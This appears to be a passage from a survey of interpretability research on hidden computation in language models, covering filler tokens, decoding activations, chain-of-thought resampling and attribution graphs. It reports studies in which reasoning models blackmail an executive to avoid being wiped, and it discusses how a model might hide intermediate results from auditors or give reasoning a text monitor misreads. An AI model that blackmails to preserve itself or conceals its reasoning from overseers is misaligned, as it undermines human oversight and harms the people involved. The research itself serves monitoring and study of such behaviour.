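Twelve positions account for most of the first number's effect, so the lens is detecting information that the model uses. The unmarked positions still moved the donor's answer by 12 places, so they also carry some usable information, but the lens read it too rarely to mark them.

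### Recovering numbers without an answer key

The lens readings so far depend on knowing which numbers to look for. An auditor would not know them. Brauer and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that needs no correct answers and no training. It has four stages:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the network, layers 30 to 60. For every token, subtract its average probability at that layer and position across all examples, which removes tokens such as "filler" that score highly whatever the question is.
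3. Add up the remaining scores across layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give these 50 tokens and their scores to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

If pₑ(t | ℓ, i) is the lens probability of token t in example e, and p̄(t | ℓ, i) is its average over the examples, the total for each token is

Sₑ(t) = Σ over ℓ and i of [ pₑ(t | ℓ, i) − p̄(t | ℓ, i) ].

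The procedure keeps only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position, then adds up their scores. A token can make the final list with one high score or many lower ones.

One list for a two-fact question begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5", "Np" and "Californ" appear further down. Boron is element 5, neptunium (Np) is element 93, and californium is element 98, the sum of those two numbers. A reader who knows some chemistry can nearly reconstruct the calculation from this list.

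The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. They saw neither the question nor the answer, but were told whether to look for one number, two numbers or a concept. The table covers only questions that the first model answered correctly. "Without a judge" means the value was among the two highest-scoring numbers or, for names, the two highest-scoring words. A judge got credit if the value was among its top two guesses. In the two-fact task, both numbers had to be in the top two.

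| Hidden value | Model | Without a judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two retrieved facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Middle value in a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

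This is the basis for the paper's summary figures of 35–85% without a judge and 82–94% with the better judge. The conference abstract by Brauer and colleagues covers only three kinds of task, leaving out the equations, and gives 80–95%. On the one-fact task, allowing Sonnet two guesses instead of one raised its accuracy from 83.7% to 94.3%. Kimi K2.5, which developers trained to reason in writing, was as readable as its predecessor when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Without a judge, both numbers were in the top two in 80.6% of its correct two-fact answers.

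To check whether the judges succeeded by guessing what such tasks usually involve, Brauer and colleagues gave them the token list from a different question. The judges' accuracy fell to about 1%, so their success depended on information about the particular question.

Two further controls on the two-fact task tested how Sonnet used that information. The first removed everything except numbers from the lists, and Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 73.1% for Kimi K2. The lower figures are almost the same as those without a judge, so Sonnet's whole advantage came from context words such as names of elements. The second control kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, and accuracy fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

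The researchers conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list rather than generating them. The second control only partly supports this. After the researchers removed both correct numbers from DeepSeek's examples, Sonnet still named both in 39.2% of them, almost certainly by working them out from the names. An auditor can legitimately make this inference, since an element's name in the activations is also evidence of what the model was doing. But it works only in subjects where names and numbers correspond exactly. On the equations, which use nonsense variable names, the judge added almost nothing.

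When the procedure missed its target, it usually found another number from the same calculation. In the equations, the middle value had the highest total in 55% of examples. In two-thirds of the others, the top number was the next value in the chain, and it was unrelated to the problem in only 5%. But the third stage adds up scores over all layers and positions, so it loses the order in which values appeared. An auditor might get 79, 158 and 129 without learning which came first or which operations connect them.

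The method also gives some idea of how wrong answers arise. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer to a two-fact question with ten dots, both atomic numbers were in the top two 55% of the time, compared with 34% when it was right. The correct sum was there in 2% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. The researchers infer that the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them. The presence of both facts is more informative than the absence of the correct sum, since a model that had the sum in its final layers would usually give it as the answer. For capital cities, the hidden name was harder to recover when the model answered wrongly, which suggests that it had sometimes failed to retrieve the city.

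Subtracting the average requires a batch of similar prompts, which an auditor with one strange transcript may not have. Leaving this step out lowered Sonnet's accuracy on two-fact questions with dots from 82.4% to 73.8%. With counting filler, the subtraction could also do harm, because it removed numbers that were part of both the filler and the calculation.

### Patching and probing two kinds of filler in Qwen3-235B

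Baherwani and colleagues investigated why some kinds of filler help more than others. They tested Qwen3-235B on counting variables in code, using 100 tokens of each filler. A list of animals raised accuracy a lot, but the Fibonacci numbers raised it only a little.

The order of the filler mattered. Fifty animal tokens followed by 50 Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit of a full list of animals, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Early filler can influence all the filler after it, which may explain why the first half matters more, but not why adding animals in the second half hurt performance.

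The researchers then took the residual stream from a run with animal filler and patched it into a run with Fibonacci filler. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the patch recovered:

recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci).

A value of 1 means the patched run did as well as one with animal filler, and 0 means the patch did not improve performance.

| Patched layer (of 94) | Recovery |
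|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

These figures are for patches at all the filler positions together. Patching a single position recovered nothing meaningful. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers and is spread over the whole filler. But high recovery at layer 0 is almost guaranteed, because replacing the stream at the bottom of the network is nearly the same as replacing the filler words. The drop in recovery at later layers is more informative. A patch at layer 30 still works, even though the answer position reads Fibonacci keys and values in the layers below. By layer 70 a patch no longer helps, since the answer position then reads animal keys and values only in the top layers. Whatever makes the animals useful therefore seems to pass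 from the filler to later positions mostly between layers 30 and 70.

In a third experiment, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the filler and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct count from that average at several layers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75 the probe reached 70.0% with animal filler, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of about 150 problems, so gaps of a few points may be chance. The advantage for animals is more credible because it appears at every layer tested from 15 upwards. Baherwani and colleagues point out that the model may not use the information the probe detects. Unlike the unsupervised method, a probe also needs correct answers for training.

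Like patching, the probe found nothing useful at any single position, but Brauer and colleagues could often read an atomic number from one layer at one position. The models and tasks differ, and a fact with a name may be easier to find in one place than a running count. The two patching experiments also test different things. The cache transplants changed the question but kept the filler the same, so they could show that the filler held information about its own question. The patches from animals to Fibonacci numbers changed the kind of filler, so they show where the filler's influence enters but not whether it carries intermediate results.

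### Accuracy gains when the filler cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues also blocked parts of the attention in Qwen3-235B, this time on multiplication of four-digit numbers. In the most revealing condition, the filler positions could attend to one another but to nothing before them, while the answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler. The filler activations then depend only on the filler itself and its place in the prompt. The keys and values that the filler adds to the cache are therefore essentially the same for every question, so they cannot hold a partial product or any other information about the two numbers.

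| Test | No filler | Filler with normal attention | Filler that cannot read earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples, counting numbers | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| The same, in another set of runs | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Ten solved examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

In all three cases, the filler tokens helped about as much when they could not attend to the question as when they could, so work on the question at those positions cannot explain the benefit. Baherwani and colleagues point instead to shifts in attention or position, neither of which requires hidden reasoning at the filler tokens.

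The results are noisy. The first two rows describe the same task and filler, but the score without filler is 57.3% in one and 41.8% in the other, and Baherwani and colleagues do not explain why. Comparisons within a row are safer, but differences of two or three points still mean little, since four runs with counting numbers and normal attention gave scores from 47.2% to 50.8%. This variation also weakens their more detailed findings. For example, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 48.1% when they stopped the filler tokens from attending to one another. They take this as a sign that filler tokens use results computed at other filler tokens, but the drop is no larger than the variation between identical runs.

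The researchers also speculate that filler might let a model consider several candidate answers at once. They base this on the finding that, after reinforcement learning, filler slightly raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct. They say they have no direct evidence that the activations hold several candidates.

None of this contradicts the cache transplants in DeepSeek V3. A model could store useful results in the filler on one task and benefit only from the filler's presence on another. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one-fact questions from 54% to 72%. The transplants show that the model uses facts stored in the filler on such questions, but not how much of the gain comes from those facts. Researchers could test this by blocking the dots from reading the question and checking whether accuracy falls back to 54%. Neither paper reports both experiments on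 the same model and task.

### What the readings leave out

For simple retrieval and arithmetic, these experiments count against the strongest claim about hidden computation, that no available analysis of text and activations together could find it. The visible tokens revealed nothing about the computation, but the values could still be decoded, and in several cases the model causally used them. The experiments do not fully explain the computation, however. Brauer and colleagues do not know which attention heads carry information from the question to the filler and on to the answer, or whether the same heads work on written reasoning. The readings also do not show how the model adds 77 and 35 to get 112. It might estimate the sum's size and last digit in parallel, as Haiku does.

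The researchers chose tasks whose intermediate values have names, such as numbers, elements or cities. These often correspond to a vocabulary entry or a recognisable part of one, but a goal or an intention to deceive usually does not. The researchers suggest that a good judge might infer a goal or intention from related words in the list, but they have not tested this. An intermediate result such as a probability distribution over many possibilities would be even harder to identify, because no single word describes it.

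The logit lens also misses information that isn't expressed in vocabulary scores. If a layer adds a vector v to the residual stream, the lens shows only W_U · v, its effect on those scores. A later attention head reads v through its own key and value matrices, so a vector that hardly changes any vocabulary score can still affect the head. The lens also doesn't show information carried by which position a head attends to. Cache transplants copy whatever is in the keys and values, so they can reveal that such information matters, but they don't translate it into words.

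Outside researchers can apply the method only to models with open weights. Some of the largest reported gains from filler are in closed commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so only their developers could check whether the same structure exists in them. Storing the activations would be manageable for a short filler but not for long reasoning. One position in DeepSeek V3 takes about 0.9 megabytes across its layers, so 10,000 tokens would take almost 9 gigabytes, although an auditor can recompute the activations from the transcript when needed.

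The models in these experiments had no incentive to hide their work, because training had not penalised readable activations. They apparently stored 77 in a direction close to the word "77" because that was convenient. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated auditor could still decode a model trained to use extra tokens evasively. Such a model might keep its intermediate results in directions that score low on every word, or choose filler that puts misleading words in the list.

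## Interventions on written chains of thought

Unlike filler, written reasoning changes with the problem, so its words can carry results from one forward pass to the next. People read those words as an explanation, but the model may use them differently. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as stored state, meaning whatever a process must save to continue after an interruption. Stored state has to be useful to the process that saved it, but it doesn't have to explain anything to a reader.

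### Reasoning tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues imagine a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem at a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would sensibly record results, leave out most of the steps, and might use private abbreviations. A visitor who read the board could misunderstand both the notes and the method.

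A numerical example separates these two mistakes. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one depends on all the earlier ones. The last, for instance, is

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A program can produce the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by repeatedly reading the entries so far, computing the next one and adding it to the list. The list contains every value the program needs to reach 42, but not the formula. A second program could subtract ten from every number it reads and add ten to every number it writes. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. Someone who took the 15 at face value would get the stored value wrong, because it stands for 5.

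Levy and colleagues treat the tokens as the only carrier of state because the model can recompute its KV cache from them. But the activations can still hold results that don't appear in the text, as they do at filler tokens.

The proposal is conceptual. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and the models still answered correctly, so what the written reasoning says can differ from what it does in producing the answer. Researchers study how often this happens in ordinary models by changing what the model has written and observing what it does next.

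### Changing a written number

If a model reads digits as people do, changing one digit in its working should change the later digits exactly as arithmetic predicts. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model they trained to write out its working when multiplying long numbers and when finding the largest-sum path through a grid of numbers.

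In one example, the model multiplies 8493 by 7. It computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2, then computes 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, and eventually reaches 59451. The researchers changed the carried 2 to a 4. The second step then becomes 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, which changes the tens digit of the result from 5 to 7, and the model did write 59471. It used the written carry as a program uses a variable, without recomputing it from the question.

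Replacements carried through to the answer more often in the grid task than in multiplication, where the most common reason they failed to was that the model took a shortcut. In one example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 as the model multiplied 7967 by 1. The next digit in the working changed accordingly, but the model still copied 7967 as the result. A written step can look like part of a calculation without affecting its result.

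These results are evidence against a private code like the one that adds ten, at least in this model. But Zhu and colleagues had trained the model to imitate correct arithmetic, so its training did not encourage it to develop a code.

The researchers also tested how much of the text the model needs. Models trained on chains with only numbers and symbols, without words such as "carry", did about as well as those trained on full chains. They then replaced each intermediate number with a single vector that encoded its digits. Multiplication accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on four-by-five grids fell by 9%. When they made one vector cover two neighbouring grid cells, the model had to perform up to three comparisons and additions between one stored value and the next. Accuracy stayed high for values of one or two digits but fell almost to zero for larger ones. The form in which results are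 stored seems to matter less than how much the model must compute between them.

Some attention heads appear to specialise in retrieving results the model has already written. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads" that attend to the latest written result while the model computes the next. For instance, they attend to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

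### Resampling a sentence

Arithmetic predicts what should follow from a changed digit, but nothing comparable predicts what should follow from a changed sentence in ordinary prose. Researchers therefore run the model many times and compare the answers it gives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for one sentence at a time:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and choose a sentence S.
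2. Keep everything up to and including S, let the model write 100 continuations, and count the final answers.
3. Cut the chain just before S and let the model write 100 more continuations, each of which begins with a replacement sentence T.
4. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S. A separate model converts sentences to vectors, and two sentences count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.
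5. Compare the answers from step 2 with those that remain.

For the comparison, they use a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the share of answer a with S in place and p′(a) is its share after a different replacement, then

importance(S) = Σₐ p′(a) · ln( p′(a) / p(a) ).

The result is zero when the two sets of answers have the same shares, and it grows as they diverge.

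One of their questions asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the first zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. Suppose S proposes converting the number to decimal as a check, and the runs come out as follows (the counts are invented):

| Continuations | Runs | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
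|---|---|---|---|
| S kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| S resampled, similar replacement | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| S resampled, different replacement | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The importance of S is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.20), or about 0.70. Without the filter in step 4, 58 of the 100 resampled runs would have given the answer 19, and the importance would have been only about 0.13, because most replacements made the same proposal as S. But the filter leaves only 40 runs, so the 25% share has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain.

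### Which sentences mattered

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the final answer than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. In the chain about 66666, the most important sentence was the thirteenth, which proposed converting the number to decimal. A smaller model based on Llama gave similar results on the same questions.

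An older method, forced answering, ranks sentences differently. Researchers cut the chain after a sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. By this measure, calculations mattered most, and the thirteenth sentence appeared unimportant. Resampling counts a plan's effect on later work, which forced answering leaves out, and it assigns little importance to a calculation that the model would have done anyway once the plan was in place.

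The choice of questions affects what this method can show. If the model always answers a question correctly, hardly any sentence could change the distribution of answers, so every sentence's measured importance would be close to zero even if the model depended on its written working.

### How well attention agrees with resampling

Attention can be used to find influential sentences with less computation. Bogdan and colleagues averaged attention over all the tokens in each pair of sentences and found heads, which they call "receiver heads", that concentrated on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen ones.

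These heads also contribute somewhat more to correct answers than other heads do. On a separate set of maths problems, the model's accuracy was 64%. Disabling the 512 most concentrated of its 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% and 53% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

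Another measure, attention suppression, prevents all later tokens from attending to a given sentence and records how much those tokens' probabilities change. In the chain about 66666, it linked the sentence that first questioned the answer 20 to two later ones, one that reported 19 and one that explained the difference by leading zeros. Bogdan and colleagues call this structure a tentative circuit made of sentences.

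The table shows how closely the measures agree. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the sentences, or pairs of sentences, in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling and attention suppression | 0.20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 |
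| Attention suppression and receiver heads | 0.19 |

Resampling correlated positively with suppression in 19 of the 20 chains, but the agreement is weak, and an auditor with only one of these rankings could infer little about the others. For example, sentences in which the model checks its work receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little influence when resampled. Some disagreement is expected because resampling captures indirect effects that pass through other sentences, while suppression is meant to isolate direct effects. Suppression also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

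### Content that returns after removal

A model often repeats an idea that researchers have removed. If they remove a plan at sentence 20 and the model states it again at sentence 30, the final answer may not change, and the plan will seem unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, look for a close match to the removed sentence in each new continuation. If they find one, they resample again from there. The number of times they resample before the idea disappears is the sentence's "resilience". They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

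They applied this to a fictional scenario from earlier safety research, in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant at five o'clock. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

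Many of these chains contain statements that look like motives, such as "My primary goal is survival". These statements disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them altogether changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 on the KL measure. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The simpler importance measure did not show this difference because it gave all kinds of sentence roughly similar scores.

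Macar and colleagues report the weak effect of these statements as a null finding and don't claim that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. The emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt throughout. If a model forms a motive from them in its activations, deleting the sentence that states the motive does not remove it from the activations.

### Why edits by hand give different results

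Earlier studies, including one by Lanham and colleagues, often inserted sentences written by the researchers. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model itself produced at the same point. They sampled many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt or ethical concern. The handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. The sampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

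The researchers also compared the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model had changed its plan:

| Setting | Handwritten: no effect | Sampled: no effect | Handwritten: plan changed | Sampled: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Maths problems | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

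The difference must come from the wording, because the same tokens produce the same activations whoever wrote them. A typical handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", left unclear what was in doubt, and the model continued as before. A sampled insertion, "However, that's speculative", followed a particular idea about a stolen passcode, and the model dropped the idea. Models that have learned to correct their own mistakes may treat an inserted sentence that doesn't fit as another mistake to correct.

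In maths, however, the model ignored the sampled sentences more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context. They also matched sentences by meaning only loosely. One sampled sentence in the "consequences" category merely asks whether an email needs a reply. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in what the sentences say. Even so, a model that ignores a clumsy edit may still depend on its written reasoning, which weakens some earlier evidence that models disregard their chains of thought.

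### When the model settles on an answer

If a model settles on its answer before it writes any reasoning, the text may play no part in the decision. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model restates the equations, fills in B = 5 and ends with A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position on 10,000 problems, and tested whether it could read each variable's value from the activations. All values are single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

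Before the chain began, the best probe in Qwen2.5-7B could read the final answer, A, in 17.9% of problems and the intermediate value, B, in 50.5%. During the chain, both figures reached 100%. Eight other models showed the same pattern, with A never above 26% before the chain. A 7-billion-parameter model can surely add 2 and 3 in a single pass, so the low figures show what these models do when they are about to write out their working, not the most they could do without it. When a problem included a third variable that didn't affect the answer, the probes read its value at most 44% of the time.

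Activation patching supported the probe results. The researchers took activations from a problem whose answer was 7 and patched them into a run whose answer should have been 6, while holding the written text fixed. The answer switched when they patched certain equations in the chain, mainly the most recent ones that stated a needed value. Patching the original problem had little effect. This design somewhat favours finding that the model relies on the chain, because by the last step the text already contains "A = 1 + 5" and the model needs nothing else. The experiment shows that the model uses the written value when it has one, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

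Results for general knowledge were very different. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer with a probe on its activations, by forcing it to answer at that point, and by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had committed to an answer.

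On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the text showed an answer. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and considered all four options three times. The probe had put more than 90% on the model's eventual answer from the beginning. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

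GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. On these questions, the probe began near chance and improved along with the text monitor. The table shows the difference between their rates of improvement, so a value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
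| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between the two sets is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, sentences that reconsidered or reversed an earlier step were about half as frequent in chains where confidence stayed high throughout as in the others, so these sentences carry some information about the model's confidence. But they didn't reliably occur near a shift in the probe's prediction.

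"Performative" may suggest more concealment than the experiment demonstrates. The researchers told the monitor to give no answer until the model had committed to one in the text, so a gap would also appear if the model weighed the options in writing before choosing. Recalling a fact takes only one forward pass, so an early answer to a recall question isn't evidence of long hidden reasoning. The results on harder questions fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that work needing many successive steps has to pass through the text.

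Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read the activations at one token, performed near chance at predicting the answer. They succeeded only with attention probes, which learn which tokens to weight and combine activations from across the chain. This matters for explanations of single tokens, because information about the answer was present but not at any position that a simple probe could rely on.

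Models can also settle on an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues report that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning tokens. Changing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought often justified the new decision, so a monitor that read only the text would have seen plausible reasons for a choice the researchers had imposed.

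### Influence spread over many sentences

Resampling one sentence at a time can miss a joint effect, as patching one attention head at a time did in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment. If a chain gives three reasons for the same answer and any one would be enough, each reason's measured importance is near zero. Checking for repeated content doesn't solve this, because the three reasons differ in content. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully handle such cases.

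An experiment in *Thought Branches* shows how diffuse an influence can be. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least ten percentage points, and for each picked a chain that ended in B without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 continuations each time.

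As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the chain, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning": many small choices about what to recall or question favour the same answer, and a monitor may find no false sentence. The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any chain that ends in B will probably favour B more as more of it is in place, with or without a hint. Comparing these chains with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would help isolate the hint's effect.

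Measuring groups of sentences would catch more of these effects, but the compute required rises quickly. Sampling 100 continuations from each point in a 144-sentence chain takes 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the chain, they total about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times as many as the chain itself. Testing every pair of sentences would take more than a million continuations. Boppana and colleagues think thorough resampling takes too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Once trained, their probes take little enough compute to be used to stop a model early. With early stopping, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux with 68% fewer tokens.

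Pooling similar sentences across chains can reduce the computation needed. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each combination of CV and applicant's name, but only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and estimated the effect of each group. The groups accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men, although the chains almost never mention race or gender. That figure comes from a statistical model of which sentences appeared, and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. Pooling also requires many chains about the same case, so someone investigating a single incident would have to recreate the situation to generate them.

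### Words and the activations beneath them

Resampling replaces both a sentence's words and the activations at their positions. Suppose a model writes "Let me look at this again" and uses those six words like filler tokens, to compute an intermediate result. It could do the same computation over a different sentence of similar length, so its answers would not change. The original sentence would get an importance near zero even though the model had done essential computation there. When a sentence does have a large effect, resampling can't show whether later tokens used its words or something the model computed while processing them. Attention suppression can't show this either, because it blocks both.

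The hint experiment tests the effect of the written words alone. The model recomputes every activation in the transplanted chain without having seen the hint, so any increase in hinted answers must come from the text. Continuing the same partial chains with the hint still in the prompt would show how much more the hint contributes through attention and activations. Kudo and colleagues instead kept the words fixed and replaced activations, but only for short equations whose correct values they knew in advance.

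## Methods for tracing a computation through many generated tokens

Unlike Kudo and colleagues, an auditor investigating a long answer usually doesn't know the correct intermediate values in advance. Some methods for tracing the computation join explanations of single tokens into a longer one, and others describe the activations at each position in words. We can judge each method by whether it has recovered a known multi-step computation for someone who didn't have the steps in advance.

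### Joining the graphs of single tokens

To explain a longer stretch of text with attribution graphs, a researcher can work backwards:

1. Build a graph for the final token, such as the answer.
2. Find the earlier generated tokens that contributed to it.
3. Build a graph for each of those tokens.
4. Repeat until every path leads back to the prompt.

Tracing the sum "(4 + 5) × 3 − 7 =" takes one graph for each number the model writes: 9, 27 and 20. The researcher only needs to join these graphs at written tokens, because if the graph for 20 contains features at the position of the 9, it also contains whatever activated those features.

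Nobody knows in advance which tokens matter, so a 2,000-token answer may need up to 2,000 graphs. The joined explanation also accounts for less of the influence with every link, because each graph leaves some unexplained. If each link explains 90% of the influence, a chain of ten links explains 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table shows the fraction explained for a few invented values.

| Links in the chain | Each keeps 95% | Each keeps 90% | Each keeps 80% |
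|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |

The last column may be the most realistic, since pruning alone loses about 20% and error nodes block further paths.

### GraphGhost

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) automates the joining of attribution graphs for individual tokens. It builds a graph for the final answer token, then does the same for every token that contributed to it, and so on, stopping at tokens that belong to the question. It then merges all the nodes and edges into one graph.

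The merged graph for a single answer records which links exist but not how strong they are. Dai and colleagues use the strengths only when they combine graphs from many problems. In that combined graph, a node stands for a token at a given layer wherever the token appears, so the 2 in "2 × 4" and the 2 in "2 + 8" share a node. The graph can therefore show recurring patterns but not the order of steps in a particular calculation.

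The researchers first tried circuit tracing on a five-layer transformer they had trained to find short paths between numbered points. It solved 98% of the test cases. In one example, the path started at point 4 and the model had to choose the next point. Circuit tracing showed the third layer combining 4 and 5 into a representation of the connection between them. The last position then received this information, and the model wrote 5. This is a plausible account of one step, but it doesn't test joining several steps.

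In a test on real language, the researchers traced an arithmetic answer of 14 from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The graph linked the answer to numbers in the question and in the model's written working. The model had copied some of the numbers in its working, such as 30 and 28, from the question. The graph linked the digit 1 in 14 to the equals sign before it, which explains why the model wrote a number there, but not why the number was 14.

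Dai and colleagues tested whether the selected tokens mattered by giving the model only those tokens and checking whether its output kept the same meaning. GraphGhost's selections preserved that meaning more often than random or attention-based selections. The advantage was largest on maths problems, where attention-based selection did about as badly as random selection. However, the attention method was a simple one that averaged over the heads of the final layer. The test also shows only that the selected tokens are enough to produce the answer. If they include a written intermediate result, the model can reuse it even if the graph is wrong about where it came from.

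In another test, the researchers ranked the nodes of the combined graph with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. They then zeroed the activations at one node at a time and measured how often the meaning of the output changed.

| Model | Average for the top 10 nodes | Average for the next 10 | Most influential single node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 96% |
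| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 25% | 84% |

In all three models, the most influential node was the space token at the last layer. Erasing the last layer's activations at every space would disrupt almost any text, so the high figures in the last column are weak evidence about reasoning. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Muting the full stop at layer 25 made Qwen3-0.6B solve a problem about crayons that it had got wrong by counting scissors as crayons. Muting "the" at layer 20 made it switch from English to Chinese in the middle of an answer.

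GraphGhost starts from whatever answer the model wrote, so it needs no answer key. But Dai and colleagues did not compare a joined graph with a known sequence of steps, so we can't tell how many of its links are right. They acknowledge that errors in the underlying graphs can add false links or leave out real ones. Each problem took half an hour to three hours on an H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, even though the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the researchers limited answers to between 200 and 900 tokens.

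### One number for each pair of tokens

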